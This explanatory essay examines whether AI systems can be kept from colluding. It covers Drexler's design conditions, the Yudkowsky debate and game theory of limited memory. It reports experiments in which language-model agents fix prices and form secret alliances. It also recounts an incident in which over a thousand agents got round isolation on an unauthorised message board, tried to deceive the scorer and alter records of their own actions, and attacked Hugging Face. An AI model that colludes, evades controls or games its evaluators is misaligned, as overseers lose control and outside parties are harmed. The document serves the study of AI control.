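Dividing abilities among agents offers little protection if the agents cooperate to recombine them. Eric Drexler argues that designers can prevent such cooperation, even among systems far more capable than people, by controlling what each system knows and which others it can reach. He first made the argument in the technical report *Reframing Superintelligence* and repeated it with new comments in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025).

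Drexler was answering the objection that a superintelligent system asked how to keep AI safe might have its own goals and deceive the people asking. Other systems could check its answer, but they might join in the deception. Drexler argues that if designers could rule out such collusion, people could get trustworthy answers from a group of systems without trusting any of its members.

### Conditions that help or disrupt collusion

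Drexler lists six conditions that make collusion easier and six that make it harder. He also names design choices that would hinder collusion and that engineers often have other reasons to prefer.

| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with | Design choice |
|---|---|---|
| Few actors | Many actors | Ask several competing systems for proposals |
| A plan that needs only some of the actors | A plan that fails unless everyone joins | Use varied critics, any of which might expose a deception |
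| Similar actors with shared histories and goals | Different histories and opposed goals | Give proposers and critics conflicting objectives |
| Free communication | Limited channels | Connect only the components that need to communicate |
| Repeated decisions that others can observe | Single decisions that others can barely observe | Apply a fixed model to each problem afresh |
| Common knowledge of these circumstances | Ignorance of strategically important facts | Train each system on information relevant to its task |

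When designers apply a fixed model afresh to each problem, its decisions are what Drexler calls history-blind. A system that makes one decision and keeps no record has no later rounds in which others could punish it. Its discount factor, the weight it gives to future payoffs, is effectively 0, so it does better by defecting. For a critic, defecting means reporting that an answer is deceptive, which benefits the critic if the designers reward such reports.

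An agent trained on task-relevant information often lacks general knowledge of the system's circumstances. A critic might have no information about how many other critics there are, what their objectives are or whether they will receive the same answer. It would then have little basis for judging whether a conspiracy could succeed.

Adding critics, such as the verifier in a divided system, helps only if they fail independently. If ten critics each have a 20% chance of reporting a deceptive answer, the chance that none reports it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, when they decide independently, but 80% when they are copies that always make the same decision.

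Drexler assumes that designers can control what information reaches each system in training and in use. The experiments with filtering and unlearning suggest that this is difficult with language models. His argument is also about systems that answer questions, but an agent that works on one software project for days has to know what it did yesterday. Its designers cannot make it history-blind without making it much less useful.

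### Cooperation without a message

Yudkowsky's main objection, in his 2022 exchange with Drexler, was that very capable systems could cooperate without communicating. If 20 systems much cleverer than people would all do better by cooperating, he considered it hubris to expect a human arrangement to make them defect. Each could imagine the range of systems it might be dealing with, estimate how likely they were to cooperate, and cooperate if that was likely enough. People could not join such a coalition because they cannot predict the systems well enough.

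The prisoner's dilemma gives an idea of how accurate the predictions would have to be. Let q be the probability that the other player makes the same choice as the agent. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating is worth 3q on average, and defecting is worth q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 4q. Cooperating is worth more if

3q > 5 − 4q, or q > 5/7,

which is about 71%. This calculation involves only one round, so history-blind decisions do not prevent it.

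Under standard game theory, the calculation is wrong because one player's choice does not cause the other's, and defecting gives a player a better result whatever the other does. Yudkowsky relies on a different decision theory, in which an agent takes into account that agents that reason similarly will make similar choices. The dispute depends partly on whether capable AI systems would reason this way.

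Even on Yudkowsky's view, an agent's ignorance about the other player could affect its choice. Suppose the agent believes that the other player is, with probability s, a copy that always matches its choice, and otherwise expects a match half the time. The overall probability of a match is then q = s + (1 − s)/2, which exceeds 5/7 only if s exceeds 3/7 (about 43%). An agent that knows nothing about the other player might put s below that level, but one that knows its developer runs thousands of copies probably would not.

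Drexler replied that dismissing a promising approach requires something like a theorem, not general claims about "smart entities". He also objected to picturing every highly capable system as a mind with goals, since a system can perform a task at a superhuman level without being an agent. Yudkowsky did not expect a formal proof. He accepted that some possible group of 20 superintelligences would include a defector, but doubted that developers could find such a group with current training methods.

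Another participant asked why designers could not give some systems the goal of thwarting the others. Yudkowsky answered that two systems might have a reason to defect if their goals were exact opposites, but nobody can control a trained system's goals that precisely. Systems whose goals merely differ can still gain by acting together against people and dividing the proceeds.

Yudkowsky accepted that designers might keep relatively weak AGI systems from cooperating, but asked what people could do with such systems before somebody built stronger ones. Drexler answered that these systems could still excel at limited tasks such as engineering design, strategic planning and simulated attacks, and that people could use them to build defences that would hold against stronger systems later. The two therefore disagree partly about how much time and power weaker systems would provide, which experiments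 on collusion cannot settle.

### Adding a private channel

Experiments with language-model agents can test some of Drexler's conditions at today's level of ability. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents with a shared goal would start to collude if two of them could talk privately. In one task, each agent chooses a job from a list on behalf of a software engineer. The team earns points for completed jobs, especially urgent ones, and loses points if two agents choose the same job or an agent chooses one that does not suit its engineer's skills. Each agent knows only its own engineer's skills and free hours, so the agents first discuss the choices on a public channel.

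The researchers randomly picked two agents and gave them a second channel that the others could not read. They did not suggest any use for it. They compared 19 models with and without the private channel, using the same ten random starting points each time. Another language model rated the conversations for collusion on a scale from 0 to 5. To measure collusion in the agents' actions, the researchers calculated each agent's regret, the extra points it could have earned by making its best choice while everyone else's choices stayed the same. The pair's advantage is then

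average regret of the other agents − average regret of the pair.

With the private channel, the collusion rating rose by an average of 0.51 points (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). The pair's advantage rose by 0.31 (−0.52 to 1.19), so the experiment did not show that the pairs gained anything. The advantage increased for 11 of the 19 models, but about half would show an increase by chance if the channel had no effect.

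The researchers also ran GPT-4.1-mini from 50 starting points and found a clearer increase of 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. They treat this result as exploratory because they had chosen the model for its high score in the first experiment.

Even the higher ratings may partly reflect ordinary teamwork. In one example, an agent privately claims a job that suits it and suggests its partner pick another to avoid duplication, which is what the team is supposed to do. The second channel also gave the pair more chances to talk, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate this effect from that of secrecy.

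When the researchers told the pair to maximise its own combined reward, the pair's advantage rose for 15 of the 19 models. In a follow-up with GPT-5.4-mini agents instructed to collude, a monitor read the private channel and posted any coalition plans publicly. Across 40 paired runs, this reduced the pair's average advantage from 3.80 to 0.42, even though the channel stayed open.

Limiting communication can also help deceivers. In a meeting-scheduling task, each dishonest agent falsely claimed that a different colleague was unavailable. Belief in these claims often stayed low in networks where any two agents were at most two steps apart, because honest agents could check with others nearby. In a related test, the researchers gave every agent a reliable record of one colleague's availability, and acceptance of false claims about that colleague fell from 8 cases in 40 to none. Drexler's sparse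 connections might make a conspiracy harder to organise, but they could also stop honest agents from finding out they have been misled.

### Removing or limiting messages

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) first let sellers message one another, then removed the channel. Five sellers and five buyers, all language-model agents, traded for 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, so the competitive price was $90. In the basic version, every seller could send one message per round to all the other sellers.

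In some sessions, the researchers disabled the sellers' messages. In others, an overseer read the messages and rated each round from 1 to 4 for collusion. A rating of 4 permanently limited all sellers to messages of five characters. Another condition added a message from the company's chief executive threatening to decommission any seller that failed to maintain healthy profit margins.

| Condition | Average trade price | 95% interval |
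|---|---|---|
| Messages allowed | $90.52 | $88.06–92.87 |
| No messages | $87.71 | $86.18–89.69 |
| Overseer and possible five-character limit | $86.24 | $85.15–87.30 |
| Pressure from the chief executive | $96.26 | $95.84–96.60 |
| Overseer, possible limit and pressure | $96.16 | $95.65–96.55 |

Sellers that could communicate kept asking for more than the competitive price, and their asking prices grew more alike. Sellers that could not communicate stopped asking for more than the competitive price after the first ten rounds, although they still expressed some interest in coordinating in their written reasoning. The difference in trade prices between the two groups is uncertain because the intervals overlap. Communicating sellers made less total profit, about $451 compared with $613, probably because their high prices led to fewer trades.

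Sellers still tried to coordinate under the five-character limit. Some sent "~" to propose keeping prices steady, or "↓" to propose lowering them. They could still agree explicitly on a price, since one such as 92.50 fits within the limit. Average prices fell, but the sellers also knew that an overseer was reading their messages and that they could lose their trading licences. The experiment therefore cannot show how much the limit contributed.

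Pressure from the chief executive pushed prices to about $96, with or without the overseer. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that this may not have been collusion, because the executive's message told sellers that management was tracking the average price of their trades, which gave each seller its own reason to hold out for more. In either case, restricting communication did not protect buyers once the sellers' incentives had changed.

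### One agent that refuses

Drexler's varied critics are supposed to make collusion fragile, because any one of them might refuse and expose the others. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, tested what happens when a potential partner refuses. They placed four agents in competitive games and offered one a secret tool, either a private channel or strategic hints. They told the agent that the tool was unfair to the other players. If the agent accepted, it had to choose a partner, and the tool became active only if the partner also agreed.

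Ten of the 12 models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time, while Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every offer. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 usually chose Claude as their partner, so its refusals had a large effect. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of hints, but only 3% of those offers led to an active alliance, compared with 5% for DeepSeek-R1. Offers of a private channel led to an alliance 30% of the time for GPT-4.1 and 23% for DeepSeek-R1. Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always invited GPT-4.1 to share the hints, and 97% of those offers led to an alliance.

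A refusing agent therefore stopped most of the alliances that depended on it and had no effect on the others. The procedure also gave the first agent only one attempt. If one of its three possible partners always refused and the other two always accepted, a first agent that could ask a second partner would always succeed. The partner also could not report the invitation, although exposing deception is a critic's main purpose in Drexler's design.

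The refusals also depended on wording. When the researchers described the tools as private and exclusive, without calling them unfair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the private channel every time and the hints 49% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time. Both models accepted harmless tools described in the same way at most 37% of the time, so they were not simply agreeing to everything. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, showed the same sensitivity to wording. Such refusals offer little security, since an agent recruiting partners has no reason to call its plan unfair.

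When Zeng and Rudzicz removed the instruction to maximise survival and points, some models behaved very differently. GPT-4.1 accepted the hints only 14% of the time, though it still always accepted the private channel. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the hints 24% of the time and the channel 68%. The open-weight models' behaviour did not change.

When alliances formed, they helped their members. The researchers tested four small open-weight models in Liar's Bar, a card game in which players can challenge one another's claims. Once two agents had a private channel, they challenged other players' claims 31% of the time instead of 98%, and their average score rose from about 10 to 32 points per game. Nearly three quarters of their secret messages contained a promise not to challenge each other.

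An agent's refusal to collude also has no effect if the coalition does not need that agent. In the hospital task from *COLOSSEUM*, several agents manage departments and one distributes scarce supplies. Coalitions that included the supply agent usually achieved their aims, while coalitions of only department agents often failed. Adding more departments would not make collusion much harder if the supply agent could do most of the damage with one partner.

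### Similar agents

Drexler expects similar agents to collude more easily than different ones. Agrawal and colleagues compared auctions with five sellers. The average trade price was $91.44 when all five ran on GPT-4.1, $88.63 when all five ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and $89.37 when three ran on GPT-4.1 and two on Claude.

If mixing the models had no effect, the mixed group's price should have been about 0.6 × $91.44 + 0.4 × $88.63 = $90.32. The actual price was about a dollar lower, but its 95% interval, from $87.82 to $90.97, includes the expected figure. The mixed sellers also made the highest total profit, although the difference may be due to chance. These results give little support to the idea that diversity alone protects buyers. Because the sellers could exchange messages, the experiment does not show whether similar models coordinate better when they cannot communicate.

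Self-play gives better evidence that copies of an agent can coordinate without communicating. The Diplomacy agent DORA coordinated with copies from its own training run but not with copies from another. Language models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they may have more training history in common than the two groups of DORA agents did. A designer who buys models from several companies may therefore get less diversity than expected.

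### The Hugging Face incident

These experiments involved at most ten agents. In July 2026, more than a thousand agents at OpenAI communicated despite controls meant to keep them apart, and many of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. In each exercise, an agent must use a specified weakness in a program to retrieve a flag, a piece of data that proves it succeeded.

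OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to isolate each one completely from the others. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were running with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI's controls were also meant to keep them off the internet. These controls restricted contact but left the agents able to write messages, make plans and reason about what other agents might do.

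The fullest independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that some of the exercises were impossible by mistake and that agents stuck on them usually started looking for ways to cheat. On 8 July, one such agent set up an unauthorised message board. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

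At first, agents mostly asked each other for help. They then pooled information and divided the work, and agents with identical exercises formed teams. An agent that joined about ten hours after the board was created received the founder's research and took over much of the coordination. While active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board, and the agents that received them often delegated parts to others. In the investigators' random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. The group also developed conventions, such as using HOLD, VETO and STOP to manage shared projects.

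The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July and grew out of one of these projects. About 700 agents took part. By that afternoon, they made up the vast majority of the agents using the board, and about 60% of its messages and files concerned the attack. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and refused to join, but the others continued.

### What the agents were after

METR examined the messages and the agents' written reasoning and concluded that the agents' main motive was to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Early reports had suggested that they were looking for the test answers, and Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had searched Hugging Face's datasets for solutions.

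Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any exercise, so they had little need for an answer key. But they had concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that the scorer would check how they obtained the flag and reject it if they had cheated. They therefore looked for ways to deceive or alter the scorer, and tried to tamper with the records of their own actions. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented the check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

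Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, summarises the investigation and gives other reasons why agents joined. Some joined to get solutions to particular exercises, and others to get login details or shared computing resources. He adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, although they tried to alter the records.

Tomašev and colleagues would hide how oversight works so that agents cannot exploit it, but hiding it can also give agents a reason to investigate. At OpenAI, hundreds of agents investigated a scorer because they were uncertain about it, and they attacked another company in the process. Telling them how the scorer worked would not have solved the problem either, since they could then have cheated immediately.

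The conclusions about motive are credible but not certain. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had access to about 1,300 transcripts. This was so many that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could remove confidential information from the report. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out some of what influenced its actions.

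### Drexler's conditions at OpenAI

Most of the conditions that Drexler warns about were present once the agents had found the board. Greenblatt says that the main model involved was an unreleased internal one and that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, so most participants probably ran on the same model. They could communicate freely, work together for days and see the results of earlier attempts. The agents with impossible exercises had the same goal and no reason to oppose one another. The attack did not need every agent, so one agent's refusal could not stop it. Only the number of agents fit Drexler's advice, and it did not help because more agents meant more workers for the shared projects.

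The incident shows how heavily Drexler's design relies on limiting communication. It does not refute the full design, because that would have included critics with opposing goals. The board also served as a shared memory, so even an agent that started with no history could read what others had learned. Designers who start each agent without a history would also have to keep such records out of its reach.

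Some agents also took part in experiments to gather information for the group, at the risk of failing their own exercises. Others deliberately ended their runs for the same purpose. Drexler's game theory does not account for this behaviour. Drexler asks what would make collusion a losing strategy for even the most self-interested system, but rewarding an agent for reporting the others may have less effect if it will give up its own score to help them.

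Yudkowsky's objection remains largely untested. The agents coordinated by exchanging messages, so their success provides little evidence about whether they could have predicted each other's cooperation without communicating. Many of them did not know other agents were there until they found the board.

Isolation restricts agents' opportunities to interact, so its failure does not directly test whether restricting their abilities would work. The agents still had every skill they needed to use a channel once they found one. Agents that could not recognise other agents, or could not reason about what those agents wanted, might have found the same channel and not used it. But they might also have done poorly at the hacking exercises, which require a good understanding of how other software behaves.

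Keeping agents apart during one test may also come too late. According to the security news site CyberScoop (2026), OpenAI found that the behaviour that led to the attack had appeared in its research environment more than two months earlier, and called it a failure of alignment as much as of security. Greenblatt notes that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. OpenAI therefore plans to change training and monitor the models' reasoning more closely, as well as strengthen confinement, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

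## Players with limited memory in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Drexler's history-blind systems keep no record of earlier rounds, but some agents need some memory. Game theorists have studied limits on players' memory since the 1980s and found that players with little memory can sustain cooperation that players with unlimited memory would not. A designer who only partly restricts agents' memory therefore can't count on weakening their cooperation.

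### Why a known last round undoes cooperation

Suppose two players meet in the prisoner's dilemma exactly 100 times, and both know it. As before, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In round 100 there are no later rounds to influence, so both defect. In round 99 they know that nothing they do will change round 100, so they defect there too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to round 98 and so on back to round 1. Each player ends up with 100 points instead of the 300 they would have earned by cooperating throughout.

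Threats cannot sustain cooperation in equilibrium. Suppose an equilibrium had rounds in which a player might cooperate. In the last such round, that player would gain by defecting and lose nothing afterwards, since both players were going to defect in every later round anyway. So no equilibrium can contain such a round. Neyman notes in the survey *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* that this result contrasts sharply with experiments, in which people achieve some cooperation.

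### Strategies as small machines

Backward induction assumes that players can carry out any strategy, however complicated. A full strategy for 100 rounds specifies a move for every possible history. Neyman remarks that the number of such strategies has more digits than there are letters in all the world's books.

A finite automaton is a simple model of a player that cannot do this. It has a finite set of states, including a starting state. Each state has a move, and a transition rule gives the next state from the current one and the other player's move. Tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move, needs two states.

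| State | Move | Next state if the other cooperates | Next state if the other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly (start) | Cooperate | Friendly | Hostile |
| Hostile | Defect | Friendly | Hostile |

The rule of permanent punishment also needs two. It differs only in that the machine never leaves the hostile state.

The machine's only memory is its current state, so a machine with m states can distinguish at most m situations, which corresponds to log₂ m bits of memory.

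### A hundred rounds with a cap

If both players use tit-for-tat for 100 rounds, each earns 300 points. One of them could earn 99 × 3 + 5 = 302 by cooperating for 99 rounds and defecting in the last. A machine playing this strategy has to count the rounds, because the other player's moves are the same every time and don't show which round it is. It needs a separate state for every round, 100 in all. With fewer, it would return to an earlier state by round 100 and cooperate in the last round too.

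A cruder plan works with 50 states. The machine cooperates for 49 rounds, defects in the 50th and starts again from its first state, so it also defects in round 100. In round 51 it cooperates while tit-for-tat retaliates. Its total is

(49 × 3 + 5) + (0 + 48 × 3 + 5) = 301.

A machine with 49 states or fewer that defects in round 100 must also have defected at least twice before. Each early defection loses at least one point, so together they cancel the 2 points gained at the end. Tit-for-tat is then a best reply to itself, and cooperation is stable.

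Permanent punishment holds up better. Because the punishment never ends, defection pays only in the very last round, and that takes 100 states.

| States allowed to each player | What is stable over 100 rounds |
|---|---|
| 1 | Only constant defection |
| 2 to 49 | Cooperation through tit-for-tat or permanent punishment |
| 50 to 99 | Cooperation through permanent punishment, but not tit-for-tat |
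| 100 or more | Neither rule, because a player can count to the last round |
| About 10³⁰ or more | Only constant defection, as with unlimited players |

Constant defection is stable under every cap, so a cap makes cooperation possible without guaranteeing it. The last row starts at 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 states, which gives a machine one state for every sequence of moves that the other player might have made.

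The thresholds depend on the payoffs. *Rationality and Complexity*, lecture slides on work by Papadimitriou and Yannakakis, gives a wider range for tit-for-tat, from 2 states to one fewer than the number of rounds. This is correct for the payoffs that Yue and Mengrui use in *On Complexity as Bounded Rationality*, where defecting against a cooperator earns 4 instead of 5. Defecting early then loses 2 points, while defecting in the final round gains only 1.

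### Neyman's theorem

Abraham Neyman proved a much stronger result in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985). Let T be the number of rounds, and let m₁ and m₂ be the numbers of states allowed to the two players. For every positive whole number k, there is a length T₀ such that if T ≥ T₀ and

T^(1/k) ≤ min(m₁, m₂) ≤ max(m₁, m₂) ≤ T^k,

then the game has an equilibrium in which the average payoff is within 1/k of the payoff for constant cooperation. The players choose their machines at random from a set, which game theorists call a mixed strategy.

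For example, if k = 3 and a million rounds is long enough for that k, the theorem covers every cap from 100 to 10¹⁸ states, and the players average at least 2⅔ points a round. The upper limit is surprising because a machine with far more than a million states can easily count to the last round.

Such a player does not defect at the end because the equilibrium keeps its memory full. Rubinstein (2021), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory*, describes the players as using up their states on an opening string of moves, "a password to heaven". *Rationality and Complexity* outlines a proof along these lines:

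1. Each player opens with a random sequence of d moves, its "business card".
2. For the next d rounds, the players even out any difference in their scores.
3. They cooperate for a number of rounds.
4. Each recites the two cards combined, for example by cooperating where the cards match and defecting where they differ. Then they return to step 3.

If a player deviates from the prescribed moves, the other player defects for the rest of the game. A player must remember the other player's card to reproduce the combination.

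Suppose each player has 10,000 states for 1,000 rounds, ten times as many as it needs to count them. If a card is 8 moves long, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible cards, and the player needs separate states for each, which leaves about 39 per card. That is enough for a cycle of 31 cooperative rounds and 8 rounds of recital, but not for counting to 1,000. To count to the end for a single card, the player would have to give up the states for about 25 others. It would gain a couple of points in one game out of 256, but in almost one game out of ten it would meet a card it could not remember, fail the first recital and be at war for nearly the whole game. The recitals include some mutual defection, so the average payoff in this example is about 2.8 points a round instead of 3.

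Neyman's later paper *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* shows that cooperation remains possible if just one player's cap grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of rounds, provided that neither player's cap is smaller than the number of rounds. *Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines* cites a similar finding by Lacôte, who measures a strategy's complexity by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Cooperation can last if and only if the complexity of one player's strategy is substantially lower than the number of rounds.

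If both caps are exponentially large in the number of rounds, they have no effect, and the players defect throughout. Caps that large amount to only about one bit of memory per round. The 10⁷ bits that Trazzi and Yampolskiy took from Turing would be enough to record every move by an opponent over ten million rounds. In any shorter game of known length, two players limited to that much memory would have the same equilibria as players with unlimited memory.

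*Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* criticises this whole approach because it usually gets cooperation by "exhausting" the machine with a pattern so complex that any noise destroys it. This objection is serious for the business-card scheme. If a player misreads one move in a hundred, the chance of getting through 1,000 rounds without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, and a single error can set off permanent punishment. The simple strategies that work under small caps do not need such complex patterns, but those that use permanent punishment are just as vulnerable to a single error.

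### When memory costs something

Neyman limits players' memory but does not penalise them for using all of it. Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, sets no limit but gives players a slight preference for machines with fewer states. The game has no last round, so players care first about their long-run average payoff. Between machines that earn the same, they prefer the one with fewer states, counting even states the machine never uses.

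This small cost undermines threats. When two players follow the rule of permanent punishment, neither ever enters the hostile state, so each can drop it and earn just as much. But a player who drops it is left with a machine that always cooperates, and the other player then does better by always defecting. Tit-for-tat fails for the same reason. Players keep a threat only if its states are also used in normal play.

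Rubinstein also required that neither player would want to switch to another machine at any point in the game. He proved that, under this condition, constant cooperation cannot last. The players either defect for ever or take turns exploiting each other. In the simplest such cycle, which he later called Give and Take, one player defects while the other cooperates, and then they swap. If one refuses to cooperate on its turn, the other keeps defecting until it does. With the payoffs used here, each averages 2.5 points, more than under constant defection but less than the 3 they would each get if both cooperated.

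Cooperation returns if the players' machines have to be optimal only at the start of the game, as Abreu and Rubinstein (1988) assumed in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*. The players can then use the hostile state in the opening round. In Rubinstein's example, each machine starts in a state called Showoff, in which it defects. It moves to a cooperative state once the other machine defects, and goes back to Showoff if the other defects again. Both players therefore defect in round 1, which shows that they can punish, and cooperate from round 2 onwards. Neither player can drop Showoff, because their machine would then always cooperate and the other machine would never leave Showoff.

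The example relies on a payoff of 4 for defecting against a cooperator. A player who always defects against this machine then earns 1 and 4 alternately, an average of 2.5. If the payoff were 5, the defector would average 3, the same as for cooperating, and would need one state fewer.

Memory costs also narrow the range of possible bargains. When memory is free and the game never ends, players can sustain almost any combination of average payoffs that gives each of them at least 1. Abreu and Rubinstein found that when memory is costly, players can only mix mutual cooperation with mutual defection, which gives both the same average, or alternate between exploiting and being exploited. With a payoff of 4 for exploitation, averages of 3 for one player and 2 for the other are possible if memory is free but not if it is costly. However, Hernández and Solan (2014) proved in *Bounded Computational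 Capacity Equilibrium* that the full range returns when memory is costly but players can choose their machines at random.

If the Showoff machine starts in its cooperative state, it becomes win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy that repeats its move after a high payoff and switches after a low one. Romero (2011), in *Finite Automata in Undiscounted Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, studied players who sometimes misperceive each other's moves. When he limited them to two states, win-stay, lose-shift was essentially the only strategy that led to cooperation in the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma.

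It works because the players recover from mistakes. Suppose both are cooperating and A wrongly believes that B has defected. A defects in the next round while B cooperates. A has done well and defects again, but B has done badly and switches to defecting. Now both have done badly, so both switch back to cooperation. Two tit-for-tat players would instead take turns retaliating until another mistake happened to stop them.

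### When more memory helps cooperation

Other studies find that cooperation improves with memory. *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments* describes five sessions in which people played with different amounts of memory. All five groups started by cooperating about half the time. In the session without memory, the rate fell to about 10%, while in the other four it eventually rose above 50%. This fits the first two rows of the table, since a player with a single state cannot reciprocate.

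Stewart and Plotkin (2016), in *Small groups and long memories promote cooperation*, studied the effect of extending players' memory beyond one round. In their game, each of n players decides whether to contribute an amount C to a pool. Each contribution produces a benefit B, larger than C, that all the players share equally, so the contributor has a net loss of C − B/n. With C = 1 and B = 1.2, that loss is 0.4 in a pair and 0.88 in a group of ten, so cooperation is harder to sustain in larger groups.

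Stewart and Plotkin studied an infinitely repeated game in a population whose members tend to copy successful strategies. They calculated how likely a randomly chosen cooperative strategy is to resist invasion by every kind of non-cooperative strategy, and did the same for defecting strategies. They checked their formulas by simulating a million strategies of each type. In two-player games, longer memory shifted the balance towards cooperation because it made punishment more effective, allowing players to catch opponents who defect only occasionally. Longer memory helps a population of defectors less, because they already defect and so gain little by punishing an occasional cooperator with more defection.

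They then let memory evolve in a population of ten that started with a memory of one round. When the players interacted in pairs, memory lengthened, cooperators replaced defectors, and average payoffs rose five- to tenfold. When all ten played together, memory reached only two rounds in 50,000 generations and defection remained more common. In pairs, some extra memory evolved even when it carried a penalty.

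Some strategies can sustain cooperation against any opponent, including those with much longer memories, while remembering only one round. Longer memory mainly increases the number of strategies that can do this, so one is more likely to arise in a population. It can also make new kinds of strategy possible. *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity* (Murase and Baek, 2023) studies "friendly rivals", which cooperate fully with their own kind but never let an opponent earn more than they do, a combination that is impossible with a memory of only one round.

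These findings do not contradict Neyman's theorem because Stewart and Plotkin's game has no last round. Their players can use extra memory to notice and punish defection, but not to count towards an end. The questions also differ, since Neyman asked whether a cooperative equilibrium exists and Stewart and Plotkin asked how often an evolving population will cooperate.

Nachbar's *Evolution in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* provides evidence that the known ending matters in evolving populations too. He simulated evolution in a game of fixed length, and cooperation could flourish for long periods, but defectors eventually eliminated it. He also argued that cooperation did well in the best-known earlier simulation, by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, because Axelrod had restricted the set of strategies.

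### What a memory limit takes away

The effect of a memory limit depends on what the player would have used the lost memory for. A limit that prevents a player from counting to the last round protects cooperation, because counting helps the player defect. But players also use memory to punish defections, so a limit that makes them forget a defection destroys cooperation. The number of states alone does not show which effect a limit will have. In the 100-round game, reducing a player's memory from unlimited to 49 states makes cooperation possible, but reducing it from 2 states to 1 makes cooperation impossible.

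The same applies to sellers who collude on high prices. Suppose two sellers compete under a contract that both know will last exactly 100 days. In theory, sellers with unlimited memory would undercut each other from the first day. A regulator who limited both to a few dozen states could make high prices stable, because neither could then exploit the end date. Hiding the end date could have the same effect. If the sellers think that each day has a 1% chance of being the last, their discount factor is 0.99, far above the 0.5 needed for the threat of permanent punishment to sustain high prices.

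In this model, limiting each player to one state would prevent both punishment and collusion, but only if players have no other form of memory. One extra bit is enough for permanent punishment, and a seller playing tit-for-tat can look up its rival's last move in yesterday's price list instead of remembering it.

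## Pricing and trading programs, from fixed rules to language models

Many sellers on online marketplaces use programs to check their rivals' prices and set their own. Hern (2012), in *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies*, describes software that keeps a seller's price a fixed amount, such as a dollar, below its rivals'. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, which found that over a third of vendors had automated their pricing by 2015.

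Markets are useful for studying capability restriction because researchers have given similar tasks to agents of very different ability. The simplest agents just set their price at a constant multiple of a rival's, while the most capable are language models that write and revise plans.

### Two rules and a book about flies

In April 2011, the price of a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print genetics book, reached $23,698,655.93 on Amazon. The Register (2011) quotes the biologist Michael Eisen, who worked out what had happened. Two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, each set their price by a fixed rule. Once a day, profnath changed its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook raised its own to 1.270589 times profnath's new price. Each cycle therefore multiplied the price by

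0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684,

an increase of about 27%. Starting from $100, the number of cycles needed to reach the peak is

ln(23,698,655.93 / 100) / ln(1.2684) ≈ 52,

or about seven and a half weeks at one cycle a day.

Each rule made sense by itself. According to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*, profnath wanted to be the cheapest seller by a small margin. Eisen presumed that bordeebook charged more because it did not own a copy and would have to buy one to fill an order. *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (Anderson, 2011) reported that the spiral continued until 18 April, when profnath noticed it and cut its price to $106.23. Bordeebook's program promptly set its price at $134.97, and by 23 April the price had risen to $237.19.

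These programs could not remember earlier cycles or learn, so removing those abilities could not have prevented the spiral. Its direction depended only on the product of the two multipliers, which neither seller chose or needed to know. Prices rise without limit if that product is above 1 and fall if it is below 1. If both sellers had used 0.9983, the price would have halved in about 204 cycles.

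The spiral was emergent behaviour but not collusion, since a price of $23 million helped neither seller. A maximum price in either program would have stopped it. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, note that many commercial pricing programs let sellers set one. A maximum price limits an affordance, the range of prices a program can charge, and it works however sophisticated the program is.

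### Traders that bid at random

In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993), Gode and Sunder replaced human traders with programs that made random bids and offers. The programs traded in a double auction, where buyers and sellers both announce prices and a trade takes place when a bid meets an offer. In one version, market rules prevented the programs from trading at a loss.

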